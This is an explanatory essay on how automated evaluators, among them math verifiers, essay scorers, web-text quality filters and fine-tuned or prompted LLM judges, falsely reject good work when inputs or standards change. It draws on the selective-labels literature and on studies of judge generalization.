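Most of the false rejections are in the content-only row. It now has 76 good memos for every 19 bad ones, so the probability that one of these memos is good is 0.80, but the gate still calculates 0.36. A lower threshold would let them through, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

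The gate would have rejected the same 96% of good memos if management had announced nothing and writers had dropped headings on their own. An evaluator that relies on a shortcut can fail in the same way whether the standard changed or only the inputs did. This matters for interpreting the field evidence, because in most of it only the inputs changed.

### What an audit of accepted items misses

Reading a sample of accepted items doesn't show that the gate now rejects nearly all the good memos. In a sample of 50, an editor would find about four bad items before the change and ten after it, because precision falls from 92% to 80%. The editor might conclude that the gate had become slightly too lenient and raise the threshold.

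Precision falls so little because it depends only on a ratio. Let $a_g$ be the share of good items that the gate accepts and $a_b$ the share of bad items. When half the items are good,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a_g}{a_g + a_b} = \frac{a_g/a_b}{a_g/a_b + 1}.$$

The ratio $a_g/a_b$ falls from 12 to 4, while $a_g$ falls from 0.72 to 0.04. The false rejection rate is $1-a_g$, which can't be estimated from accepted items, however many there are, without knowing how many good items arrived. If a gate started randomly discarding nine out of ten items it used to accept, its precision would stay at 92% while its false rejection rate rose to 93%.

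In the example, the share of items accepted falls from 39% to 2.5%, and a firm that switched entirely to memos overnight would probably notice the drop. A gradual change is harder to see. If only one item in ten is a memo, the gate still accepts 35% of all items, and its precision still rounds to 92%.

The gate rejects 975 out of a thousand memos, and 480 of the rejected memos are good. That is 49%, compared with 50% among all memos, so a rejection now gives almost no information about quality.

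### Why rejected items seldom get labels

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) describe it as a selection bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from diagnostic testing, hiring, policing, content moderation and credit.

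*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the problem. In one, every case has a true label, but nobody sees it for the rejected cases. In the other, a label exists only if the case is accepted. Lenders face the second version, because a loan that was never made has no repayment record. The consultancy faces the first, which is easier because the rejected memos still exist and an editor could grade a sample of them. But the firm uses the gate to save reading time, so as long as people trust the gate, reading rejected memos looks like a waste of that time.

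Statistical corrections are a poor substitute for reading. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the standard adjustments for biased samples often fail under selective labels, even when the analyst can observe everything that influenced the decisions. The invented gate shows one way this can happen. Reweighting gives more weight to the labeled members of an underrepresented group, but the gate accepts no memos without headings, so that group has no labeled members.

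The alternative is to guess the missing labels. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that a model's average error cannot be determined from selective labels without further assumptions. One approach it discusses, reject inference by extrapolation, fills in the unknown outcomes with a model's predictions. If the consultancy did this using the probabilities learned from its old reports, it would estimate that the 975 rejected memos include about 200 good ones, fewer than half of the true 480. The estimate would be too low because it relies on the same learned probabilities as the gate.

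### Correct answers in an unexpected form

The best counts of false rejections come from mathematics, where researchers can establish whether a rejected answer was right. Developers often train language models on problems with known answers, using a program called a verifier to compare each final answer with the reference. Researchers can use verifiers to measure how often a checker rejects correct answers because of their form, but many verifiers apply hand-written rules instead of learned ones, so they can't be used to study how a model acquires a shortcut. The standard for a correct answer, equivalence to the reference, stays the same throughout these studies.

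Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based verifiers on answers from a strong reasoning model, using correctness labels from GPT-4o that were checked against human judgments. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, so an audit of accepted answers would have found almost no errors. But the verifiers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, including 22% on a difficult set of math problems and over 40% in general science.

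False rejections also increased as the models giving the answers became stronger. The researchers attribute this to the rules' tendency to misjudge complex problems that only advanced models can solve. These errors made training less effective. When a small language model rechecked the rejected answers, the average score of the model being trained rose from 55.0 to 57.3 across six math benchmarks.

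In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models regrade 226,000 answers that a widely used verifier had marked wrong. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers then reviewed 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. The most common causes of false rejection were differences in language, such as words in one answer but not the other, followed by differences in formatting and in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it is not comparable with the 14% above, which is a share of correct ones.

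Small differences in form can make a verifier reject a correct answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote known answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. With one verifier's default setting, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a period at the end of an expression could cause a rejection. Real answers contain these variations in different proportions, so the percentages measure how fragile the verifiers are, not how often they fail in use.

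Learned verifiers can reject good answers on a similar scale. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, the math reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If half the answers were correct, 97% of the accepted answers would be correct. In another study, a verifier that works without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

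But the survey also found that verifiers based on language models more often err by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. On the MATH-500 benchmark, one such verifier accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based verifier accepted no incorrect answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. An unfamiliar input can therefore lead a learned evaluator to accept bad work as well as reject good work. Gupta and Joshi conclude that which error a verifier tends to make depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it uses rules or a model.

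### Essay scorers on a new question

Automated essay scoring is closer to the consultancy's case, because the scorers learn from human grades. Researchers train a scorer on essays that answer one question, known as a prompt, and test it on essays that answer another. They usually measure its agreement with human graders by quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

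In *Increasing the Generalizability of Similarity-Based Essay Scoring Through Cross-Prompt Training*, Bexte, Ding and Horbach (2025) trained scorers on single prompts from PERSUADE, a collection of American school essays. Some prompts are independent, and others ask students to respond to a source text. The rubric for source-based prompts is nearly the same but also requires evidence from the source.

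| Trained on one prompt of this kind | Same prompt | Other independent prompts | Other source-based prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Source-based | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

In the first row, agreement fell by 0.08 when only the question was new, and by 0.24 when the rubric also contained an extra requirement. The new requirement probably explains part of the larger drop, but the experiment can't show how much, because the type of essay may also matter. In the second row, scorers trained on source-based essays lost 0.16 even on other source-based prompts, where the rubric was the same. Source-based essays may be harder to transfer between, perhaps because students borrow so much vocabulary from the source.

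On ASAP, an older and widely used collection, average agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.44. In this test, the standard and the inputs change together. *ICLE++* (2026) criticizes such tests because ASAP mixes narrative, persuasive and source-based essays, which graders scored with different rubrics. The size of the drop also varies between collections. *Is One Dataset Enough for Evaluation?* (Eltanbouly, Sayed and Elsayed, 2026) tested eight scorers, all designed for new prompts, on three datasets and found significant inconsistencies in their performance.

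A lower kappa does not show whether the scorer became too harsh or too lenient. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) provides the counts needed to tell. Gayed tested a 27-billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned on 480 essays from two prompts. The test used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test, written for eight new prompts, and the model received the same rubric as in training. Its rating of low, medium or high matched the human rating for 78% of the essays, with little variation between prompts. A new question alone therefore does not necessarily make a scorer less accurate.

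If "high" is treated as the passing grade, the model's false rejection rate was 27%. It gave a medium rating to 1,134 of the 4,202 essays that human graders rated high. Human graders agreed with 81% of the model's high ratings. The false rejection rate varied between prompts much more than overall agreement did. Two prompts with almost identical agreement (77.8% and 77.3%) had false rejection rates of 21% and 37%.

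Differences by first language were larger still. The model marked down 14% of high-rated essays by German speakers and 48% of those by Japanese speakers. The number of training essays from each language group does not explain this, since Korean and Spanish speakers contributed almost equal numbers but the model's scores for the two groups deviated in opposite directions. Gayed leaves open whether the model penalizes surface features linked to a writer's first language or the Japanese speakers' essays were closer to the lower edge of the high band. The three published bands are too coarse to show where essays fell within a band.

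### Essay length

Automated essay scorers have long relied on length. According to *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), an early version of e-rater produced scores that differed little from those based on length alone, and its developers deliberately reduced this dependence in the second version. The same study proposes testing for shortcut reliance by checking whether a model's scores correlate with a feature more strongly than human scores do.

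By this test, language models that have not been trained on graded essays do not over-rely on length. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) found that length correlated at 0.73 with human scores and at a median of 0.42 with the models' scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports 0.71 for human graders and 0.47 for Llama-3.1-70B. Such models may underrate long essays that human graders value. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on ASAP. In 11 of 12 set-ups, scores became harsher relative to human grades as essays got longer. A baseline that used only length reached an agreement of 0.523, compared with 0.388 for the best of these models.

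That baseline shows how much a scorer trained on human grades can gain from using length. The gain may not carry over to another prompt, even under the same standard. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, the correlation between length and human scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.80 across prompts. A scorer trained on a prompt with a correlation near 0.80 would probably give length too much weight on one near 0.58, and so mark down good short essays. The untrained models are less exposed to this problem because their scores depended on length about equally on every prompt.

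### Text filters that prefer their source

Developers of language models use quality filters to decide which web pages to train on. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the common design, in which a classifier learns to distinguish a chosen set of high-quality documents from ordinary web text. The developers then keep the pages that most resemble the chosen set. The filter can therefore reject a page because it is badly written or because it is a different kind of writing from the chosen set.

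To study this problem, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter for GPT-3 in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They trained a classifier on short word sequences to distinguish reference collections (books, Wikipedia and pages from OpenWebText) from a random sample of the web. The classifier learned to estimate the probability that a text came from the reference collections, which they label the probability of high quality. They then applied it to American school newspapers, which can be good without resembling those collections. A later survey, *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), cites evidence that filters of this type may remove good text written in dialect or colloquial language.

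Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. They scored both versions with three filters meant to select educational text. The rewrite raised the average score from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 5. At the usual threshold of 3, the filters accepted between 5% and 7% of the rewritten pages after rejecting the originals.

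The researchers interpret these cases as bad pages that the filters wrongly accepted after rewriting. But if educational value depends only on content, a filter that rejects one version and accepts the other must be wrong about one of them, and it could equally have been wrong to reject the original. The human ratings offer some support for the researchers' interpretation. On 100 documents chosen from those with the largest changes in score, human raters gave an average of 0.77 points less than the type of language model that had supplied the filters' training labels, which suggests the scores were generally too high. There may still have been false rejections among the other pages, and some rewritten pages may have been clearer than the originals and deserved their higher scores.

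Nobody can calculate a false rejection rate for these filters as researchers can for math verifiers. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) notes that there is no universal standard for high-quality data, so a rejected page has no agreed correct label. In the rewriting experiment, the standard was at least nominally fixed, and only the style of the inputs changed.

The standard changes when developers reuse a filter for another purpose. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz compared 26 subject areas and found that the original filter strongly favored some, with science among the highest-scoring. They warn that this could become a problem for developers whose intended use is in a low-scoring area. A team that needs everyday conversation or fiction would then lose much of the text it wants, even though the filter still works as designed.

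## Fine-tuned evaluators on criteria and inputs they were not trained on

A fine-tuned judge can be easier to redirect than a text filter because it also takes a prompt. If the consultancy had fine-tuned a language model on its editors' verdicts, it could replace the old rubric in the prompt with the two-page rule and keep using the judge. This works only if the rubric still affects the verdict after training.

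### How a rubric loses its influence

Suppose every training example consists of the same rubric $r_{\text{old}}$, a report $x_i$ and the editors' verdict $y_i$. Fine-tuning adjusts the judge's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, r_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the judge gives to a verdict. Every term contains the same rubric, so the loss depends only on how the judge behaves under that rubric. Compare a judge that computes $s(x, r)$ for any rubric it receives with one that computes $s(x, r_{\text{old}})$ whatever the prompt contains. Both have the same loss, and both get the same score on held-out reports graded under the old rubric. They differ only once someone changes the rubric.

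The loss does not force a judge to ignore its instructions, and a light training run may preserve the underlying model's ability to follow them. But nothing in the data protects that ability. In the extreme case, the judge classifies reports the same way regardless of its instructions. A fine-tuned moderation model could likewise keep applying the old policy after a platform revises it. Experiments are needed to determine how far this goes in practice.

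### Four early judges outside their own tests

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of how fine-tuned judges perform outside their training, and its results were discouraging. It tested four early judges built from open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. JudgeLM and PandaLM had learned to compare two answers, Prometheus to score single answers, and Auto-J to do both. The study ran each judge on all four developers' test sets, with minimal changes to the prompts. The first three columns show how often a judge's choice between two answers matched the reference verdict, and the last shows the correlation between its scores and the reference scores.

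| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Judges did worst when the form of the task was unfamiliar. On JudgeLM's test, Prometheus was 24.6% accurate when the prompt asked it to choose between two answers, and 54.2% accurate when the researchers had it score each answer separately and compared the scores. Much of the failure therefore came from the form of the request, and Prometheus could still distinguish better answers from worse ones to some extent. Auto-J, which was trained on both forms of task, transferred best.

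The four tests also differ in their questions, answers and labelers, so the results in the table reflect input shift as well as new instructions, and possibly different labeling standards. GPT-4 supplied the labels for JudgeLM's and Prometheus's tests, which probably favors GPT-4 on those tests.

A second experiment used LLMBar, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other does not. In its four adversarial sets, the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. The fine-tuned judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8% on these sets, while GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. Guessing would score about 50%, and the fine-tuned judges fell below that in all sixteen combinations of judge and set, so they were detecting a difference between the answers and preferring the wrong one. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs they scored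 53% to 70%, still far below GPT-4's 93.5%.

In the experiment closest to a requirement change, Huang and colleagues had Auto-J and Prometheus grade one specific aspect, such as factual accuracy, toxicity or safety. They ran each judge with its original, general prompt and with a prompt adapted to the aspect. The adapted prompt lowered accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.1 points, though it should have helped if the instructions mattered. The researchers concluded that both judges had lost their general ability to understand instructions.

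The ninth comparison, on the safety test SALAD-Bench, doesn't fit that conclusion. The adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so the prompt's instructions still had some effect. The study also reports no results for GPT-4 with a general prompt, so it doesn't show how much an aspect-specific prompt would have helped a judge that does follow instructions.

The evidence was clearer when the judges were asked to write an explanation before giving a verdict. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept their original output format and did not explain first. Adding graded examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%, but it also cut GPT-4's from 75.8% to 64.9%, so that result is weaker evidence about the effect of fine-tuning.

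Huang and colleagues argued that fine-tuning had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers. To support this, they trained an ordinary classifier on each judge's data, using a DeBERTa model about twenty times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter judge. The classifier scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, where the released judge scored 82.4%, and 72.3% on PandaLM's, where the released judge scored 69.0%. On Prometheus's test, its correlation was 0.84 and the released judge's was 0.86. It did much worse only on Auto-J's test (31.7% against 53.6%), possibly because many of the test's items exceed the 512 tokens the classifier can read.

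A classifier that matches a judge on the developers' own test shows that a judge can do well on that test without being able to follow varied instructions. A high score is therefore no evidence that the judge has kept this ability, although the match does not prove that the judge and the classifier work the same way internally.

As a remedy, the researchers sent GPT-4 the half of the items on which the judge was least certain. To estimate its certainty, they measured how widely the judge spread its probability over possible next words, then subtracted the same measure for the model it was fine-tuned from, to isolate the confidence that comes from fine-tuning. Across four tests, this raised JudgeLM's average accuracy from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%, with half as many GPT-4 calls.

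This can catch items that look unlike the training data, but not a familiar report that now deserves a different verdict. If the firm doesn't change the prompt, the judge's confidence in that report is the same as before the requirement changed. If the judge ignores the prompt, adding a new rubric to it won't change that confidence much either.

### Training on many criteria

Later developers tried to keep judges from ignoring their instructions by varying the instructions during training. When the correct verdict depends on the rubric as well as the answer, a judge that ignores the rubric can no longer reduce its loss as far as one that uses it.

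*Prometheus 2* (2024) combined the weights of two judges, one for scoring single answers and one for comparing pairs. On out-of-domain comparison tests, its gap to proprietary models was at most half that of earlier open judges. But an out-of-domain test may contain new kinds of answers under a familiar standard, so a good result does not necessarily show that a judge can apply new criteria.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested new criteria more directly in *RewardAnything*. They wrote 200 principles, such as favoring clear language without jargon, and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. Each training example contained a principle, a prompt, a list of answers and their ranking under that principle. Four large language models supplied the rankings by consensus, and human annotators checked those in the test set. The judge started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

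| Version | Accuracy on unseen principles |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning | 71.3% |
| Full method | 81.9% |
| No principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |
| No written reasoning before the scores | 73.9% |

Fine-tuning therefore does not always destroy a judge's ability to apply new criteria, and here it improved that ability by more than ten points. But in the fourth row, supervised fine-tuning with the same varied principles left the judge nine points worse than no fine-tuning, so varied criteria were evidently not enough by themselves. Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge to reproduce given outputs, while reinforcement learning lets it write its own evaluations and rewards those that come close to the reference ranking. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to memorization, which is plausible with only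 about 4,000 training examples.

The test may also be easier than it looks, because a judge could get many of the rankings right without considering the principle much. The researchers told the models that wrote the answers which principle to follow, so a more capable model would tend to write an answer that was both better in general and closer to the principle. FsfairX, a reward model trained on one fixed set of preferences, reached 71.4%, about the same as the untuned Qwen3-8B.

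*RLBFF* (2025) followed a similar strategy with 1,414 principles. It also introduced a test for qualities such as clarity and repetition, because two common benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, mostly measure whether a judge can recognize a correct answer. A judge's rank on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a rule on format or length.

In the largest effort, *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a family of judges called FARE on 2.5 million examples. The examples cover five forms of task, including comparing pairs, rating single answers and finding the faulty step in a solution. The larger FARE judge beat gpt-oss-20B, the open model it was fine-tuned from, by 0.6 to 15.3 points on all five comparison benchmarks in the study.

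The developers wrote a separate rubric for each source dataset, so the rubric never changes within a dataset. If datasets are easy to tell apart, a judge could learn which standard applies to each kind of item while making little use of the rubric's text. To rule this out, training would have to include the same item under different rubrics, with different correct verdicts.

Developers can also fine-tune a judge on labels for the new task itself. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), fine-tuning with 256 human labels raised accuracy on LLMBar from 43.7% to 88.1%. Fine-tuning didn't help on JudgeBench, where length doesn't indicate which answer is better. This suggests that the labels mainly changed which surface features the judge preferred, and did not make it better at assessing content. If the wrong answer in each pair usually looks more polished, a judge could score well by learning to prefer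 the plainer one.

### A cue in the labels

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found fine-tuned judges relying on a cue of this kind. In failure attribution, a judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step where it went wrong. Xu and Gao examined a benchmark called Who&When Pro, whose developers deliberately cause each failure by adding an instruction at one step that makes the agent err, then letting the run continue.

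The audit's main experiment used 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text-based game, with 30 steps per run. In 310 of these runs, the step with the injected error is the last one that includes the agent's written reasoning, and later steps contain only actions and observations. Anyone can therefore find the error in those runs by picking the last step with reasoning, without reading the log's content.

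Xu and Gao fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, on the labels, with two training runs each. On tasks absent from their training data, the judges were 99.7% to 100% accurate, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then had another language model write a plausible sentence of reasoning for every empty field after the error. The original text and the faulty step stayed the same, but the reasoning now continued to step 30.

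| Version of the log | Fine-tuned 1.5B (two runs) | Fine-tuned 8B (two runs) | Untuned 8B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0%, 99.7% | 99.7%, 99.7% | 51.4% | 58.8% |
| Task-related reasoning added after the error | 2.3%, 0.6% | 64.0%, 68.8% | 46.9% | 54.7% |
| Generic sentence added after the error | 70.4%, 40.5% | 86.5%, 98.4% | 50.5% | 61.1% |
| Generic sentence added before the error | not run, 100.0% | not run, 99.7% | 53.1% | not run |
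| All reasoning removed | 8.4%, 8.4% | 8.7%, 15.8% | 9.6% | 15.1% |

The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points when the reasoning was added. The added text was somewhat distracting, but that explains only a small part of the loss, because the untuned 8B model lost just 4.5 points, GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. A simple word-based classifier that scores each step in isolation, and so cannot detect where the reasoning stops, also lost 9.0.

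The generic sentence, which states only that the trajectory continues with the information available at that step, provides another control. Placing it in every step before the error did not change where the reasoning ended or lower the judges' accuracy. Placing it in the empty fields after the error lowered accuracy in all four fine-tuned judges, by between 1.3 and 59.2 points. Rewording the reasoning at the faulty step made no difference to the two fine-tuned judges tested, so they did not depend on its exact phrasing.

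Both judges evidently relied on where the reasoning ended, but in combination with something else. If they had simply learned to pick the last step with reasoning, their answers would have moved to step 30, but at most 26 of about 310 did so in any run. Most of the smaller model's answers moved to step 29 instead, and the larger model's changed answers were typically around step 25. A test that only checked whether answers moved to step 30 would have missed this reliance.

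The larger model still found the error in about two-thirds of the altered logs, but this doesn't show that it had also learned to check the agent's steps against each other. The classifier that reads one step at a time still found 91% of the errors in the same logs. The wording of a faulty step is apparently enough to identify it, either because the mistake is obvious or because injecting the error left traces in the text.

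The experiment covers one agent, one method of injecting errors and two small models, but it confirms that testing on held-out data can fail to reveal an evaluator's reliance on a shortcut. Although none of the test tasks appeared in training, the same process produced all the logs, so the cue was as reliable in the test data as in the training data.

### When newer models write the answers

Xu and Gao changed the logs by hand. Judges of AI answers also face a change that nobody designs, as new language models replace the ones whose answers they learned to grade. Singh and colleagues studied this in the experiment with older and newer models' mathematics answers. Their framework separates the questions in a judge's input from the answers. For a judge that compares two answers, the distribution of inputs is

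$$\mathcal{X} = \mathcal{Q}\times\mathcal{R}\times\mathcal{R},$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the distribution of questions and $\mathcal{R}$ the distribution of responses. Either can change while the other stays fixed.

The mathematics questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style problems. The "weak" group consisted of older models, including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B, and the "strong" group consisted of newer ones, including Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B. The weak and strong sets used the same questions. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognizing the better model's style. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct answer when shown the answers in both orders, which a random guesser would do 25% of the time.

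The judge's instructions were always to put correctness first and to ignore style, length and formatting. Because these criteria never changed, the results measure input shift and can't show how much worse the judge would do if the requirements changed.

Two of its measures concern newer answers. Write $J_{\text{weak}}$ for a judge trained on weak models' answers and $J_{\text{strong}}$ for one trained on strong models' answers, and let the subscript of Acc indicate whose answers the judge is grading. Then

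$$\text{FutureProof} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}}),$$

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}).$$

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it grades new answers instead of old ones. RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy gained on new answers by replacing the old judge with one trained on new answers.

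Singh and colleagues trained three base models as judges in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the judge to imitate correct judgments written by GPT-4o. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it to make a correct judgment more probable relative to an incorrect one, and the third method combined SFT and DPO. The table shows the differences in percentage points on DeepScaleR, calculated from the study's accuracy figures. The first column shows the result of applying the FutureProof formula to the base models before any judge training.

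| | Untrained | SFT | DPO | SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof, Llama-3.1-8B | −3.0 | −4.2 | −5.5 | −3.2 |
| FutureProof, Ministral-8B | −4.7 | −4.0 | −1.6 | −3.5 |
| FutureProof, Mistral-24B | −2.7 | −0.9 | −3.2 | −6.2 |
| RefreshAdvantage, Llama-3.1-8B | | +0.3 | +7.0 | +4.0 |
| RefreshAdvantage, Ministral-8B | | +2.0 | +4.3 | +7.6 |
| RefreshAdvantage, Mistral-24B | | +1.1 | +4.4 | +5.9 |

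FutureProof was negative in all nine settings, and the researchers conclude that current training methods do not produce judges that generalize to stronger models' answers. But the untrained models also lost accuracy, by an average of 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the nine trained judges. Much of the decline may therefore come from harder pairs rather than a mismatch with the judge's training data, since a stronger model's wrong answers are probably more convincing.

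RefreshAdvantage avoids this difficulty because both judges grade the same answers. It was positive in every setting, from 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT alone and from 4.0 to 7.6 with the two recipes that used DPO. Ministral-8B with the combined recipe had the largest gain. (The study's text lists 7.6 points for Mistral-24B with DPO, but its accuracy table shows 4.4 for that judge.) Training on outdated answers therefore did reduce accuracy, though moderately.

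The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, where FutureProof ranged from −0.1 to −1.8 points and RefreshAdvantage from 1.3 to 4.4. A figure measured in one field may not apply in another.

### Retraining and continual training

Retraining the judges on newer answers did little harm to their accuracy on older ones. On weak models' answers, the retrained judges' accuracy was between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher on DeepScaleR than that of judges trained on such answers, and between 0.2 points lower and 1.4 points higher on MMLU-Pro. A team that retrains its judge could therefore usually keep using it to evaluate older systems.

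Continual training starts from the old judge and trains it further on new answers, which takes less compute than full retraining. Singh and colleagues did this for the three DPO judges on DeepScaleR, with one extra pass through the strong answers, whereas full retraining used three passes.

| Accuracy on strong models' answers | Old judge | Continually trained | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
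| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The continually trained judges remained about 4 points behind those retrained from scratch, and only the Llama judge clearly improved on its old version. These figures do not support the researchers' claim that continual training largely eliminated the benefit of retraining.

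FutureProof improved for all three, but the measure can improve even when the judge does not. For Ministral-8B, it rose from −1.6 to −0.4 because accuracy on weak answers fell from 56.4% to 55.3%, which narrowed the gap, while accuracy on strong answers did not improve. A team comparing ways to update a judge should check accuracy on the new answers as well as the gap between old and new.

These results come from a setting that kept the judge close to its starting point. With a looser setting, the Llama judge gained 4.5 points on strong answers, but Ministral-8B lost 1.7 and Mistral-24B lost 3.0. More passes through the new answers might have helped, but the study does not test this.

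Another option is to prepare the judge for new answers in advance. Citing the shelf-life results, Xu and colleagues collected answers from 12 models in 6 families for FARE. This should make the judge less dependent on patterns in the answers of any one generation of models, although the collection can't include answers from models that don't exist yet.

### New questions

Training had a clearer effect on how judges handled new questions. Singh and colleagues tested each judge on fresh answers to questions from its training data and on answers to questions it had never seen. The same models wrote the answers in both cases. On DeepScaleR, accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest drop was 10.2 points, from 81.3% to 71.1%, for the Mistral-24B judge trained on strong answers with the combined recipe. The untrained models lost at most 1.7 points, so the unseen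 questions were not much harder. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell in all twelve comparisons, by 1.1 to 4.5 points.

One likely explanation is that the judges partly memorized answers. A mathematics problem has a single correct answer, so a judge that has seen several pairs of answers to the same problem can learn that the result is 42, for example, and recognize it in a new solution without following the argument. This doesn't help it judge other problems. The judges that gained most from training also tended to lose most on unseen questions, as one would expect if part of the gain came from memory.

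Singh and colleagues suggest exposing judges to the questions they are likely to evaluate. That makes sense for a fixed benchmark, but most of the consultancy's reports will be about new clients and problems. To estimate how its judge will do on those, the firm should keep all reports on each project together in either the training set or the test set.

### Why the same update is riskier after a requirement change

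In the shelf-life study, the old labels remained correct, and an answer key could supply correct labels for any number of new answers. The consultancy has neither advantage after the switch to memos. Its editors must grade the new documents themselves, and some of their old verdicts contradict the new ones. If the firm trained a judge on both sets without indicating which rubric applied to each example, a ten-page report would be labeled acceptable in one part of the data and unacceptable in the other.

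In continual training, keeping the updated judge close to the old one was reasonable in the shelf-life study because correctness meant the same thing before and after. After a requirement change, it would help preserve the outdated standard. A test on old labels would then favor the judge that had changed least, even if that judge still rejected every good memo.

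## Prompted judges that receive a new rubric

If the consultancy's gate is a general-purpose language model with a rubric in its prompt, the firm can introduce the two-page rule by editing a sentence, without retraining the judge or relabeling old reports. But the edit will change verdicts only to the extent that the judge relies on the rubric, and it won't change the preferences the judge acquired in training.

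As with fine-tuned judges, agreement with the editors under the old rubric can't show whether a prompted judge relies on the rubric. Researchers have therefore removed parts of the rubric to see how much they contribute, or changed it so that the correct verdict changes.

### How much a detailed rubric adds

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) took the first approach with eight collections of human-rated text and 34 criteria. A generic prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. A second prompt added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", and a third added its definition and a description of each score. The study also tested perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the model, without any prompt. The table shows the average correlation with human ratings.

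| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric | Perplexity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | not run |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | not run |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |

Giving GPT-4 Turbo the name of the criterion raised its agreement with people by 0.054, and adding the rest of the rubric raised it by only another 0.001. Phi-3 agreed with people less when given the full rubric than when given the name alone. Mistral's scores never agreed with people as well as its perplexity did, even with the full rubric.

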